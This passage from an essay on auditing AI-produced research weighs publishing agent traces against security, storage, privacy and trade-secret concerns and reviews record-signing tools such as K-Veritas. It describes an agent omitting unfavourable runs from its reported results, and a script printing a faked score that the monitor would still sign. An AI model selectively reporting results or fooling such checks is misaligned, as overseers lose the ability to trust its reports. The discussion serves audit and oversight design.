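Two collections of AI-produced research from 2026 went much further. *Into the Unknown* released the judge's 540 verdicts and the full folder from every run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues call it the first benchmark that lets anyone directly examine where each reported number came from. The *LoopTitan* collection includes failed and stopped runs, which researchers usually leave out of a paper.

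How much a missing trace matters depends on the kind of result. If an agent produces a formal proof, a proof assistant program can check every step without any record of how the agent found it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, but they can do so from the statement itself. Ding and colleagues also mention AlphaTensor, a 2022 system that searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer operations. Anyone can check its formulas by multiplying them out. For results like these, the trace would be useful mainly for establishing how much of the work the AI did.

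An experimental result rarely comes with a complete test of this kind. If an agent reports that a new training method lowers a model's error, another team can rerun the code and get the same result without learning that the agent left out less favourable runs. An auditor needs the trace to detect that omission.

### Reasons for withholding a trace

Security is a serious reason not to publish raw transcripts. If an agent opens a file containing a password, Claude Code writes the password into the transcript unencrypted. Anthropic suggests two ways to reduce this risk. One is to keep transcripts for less time, which is sensible for a programmer but bad for research records. The other is to block the agent from reading files with credentials, which doesn't require deleting transcripts sooner. A laboratory could also remove any remaining passwords and encrypt the archive.

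Storage cost is a weak reason for deleting text. Willison had 379 megabytes of Claude Code transcripts, which would cost about 80 cents to keep for seven years at a typical cloud storage price of about 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month. Trained models cost more to store. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so keeping 100 versions for seven years would cost about $2,900. A laboratory could reasonably delete most of those versions if it kept the code, settings and seeds needed to train them again.

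Privacy is a harder problem because customers may be best protected if the provider keeps nothing. The two largest American developers differ on this. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for misuse across several requests without OpenAI keeping the prompts or responses. Customers could store the data themselves or have OpenAI store it under encryption keys that the customers control, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

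Under zero retention, the provider keeps no copy of the calls, so there is no second record like the one Dai and colleagues used to confirm their ledger. A hospital that analyses patient data might still be right to choose zero retention, but it would need someone else to hold an independent copy.

Companies may also want to protect unpublished ideas and proprietary data. To allow for this, Keita and Homan's program, K-Veritas, observes an experiment without reading its data. It records hashes of the code, settings and output, along with the reported scores and the computer's activity. An independent service signs this record with a key that the author does not have. The service also registers every run when it ends, including failed ones, so a reviewer can see how many runs were observed, but the author could still do other runs on an unobserved machine.

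Keita and Homan argue that faking a convincing run would take most of the work of real research. That seems too optimistic, because an author could train a mediocre model for the full time and have the script print a better score at the end. K-Veritas would sign an accurate record of what the script printed, and a reviewer would have to read the code to discover that the score was fake.

Confidential access would let an auditor do that without publishing the code. University investigators already work this way. The Office of Research Integrity lists proprietary source files and medical records among the evidence they may need, and advises them to consult lawyers about privacy before they collect clinical records. A journal could appoint an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement and reads the trace on the laboratory's own computers. Trade secrets and patient privacy are good reasons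 to limit who sees a trace, but they don't justify refusing every auditor.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a narrower form of access. Their recorder encrypts each event with its own key but leaves basic details readable, such as the time and the tool used. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand would receive only those three keys, decrypt the events and check them against the hashes in the log.

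This suits an allegation about a particular result better than a general audit. RIDAR found many violations only by reading the whole trace, which three isolated events would not allow. The method also depends on the operator's cooperation. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that posting a hash on a blockchain doesn't make the underlying record available. If the operator deletes the encrypted events or refuses to release the keys, the auditor can prove that the events were recorded but cannot read them.
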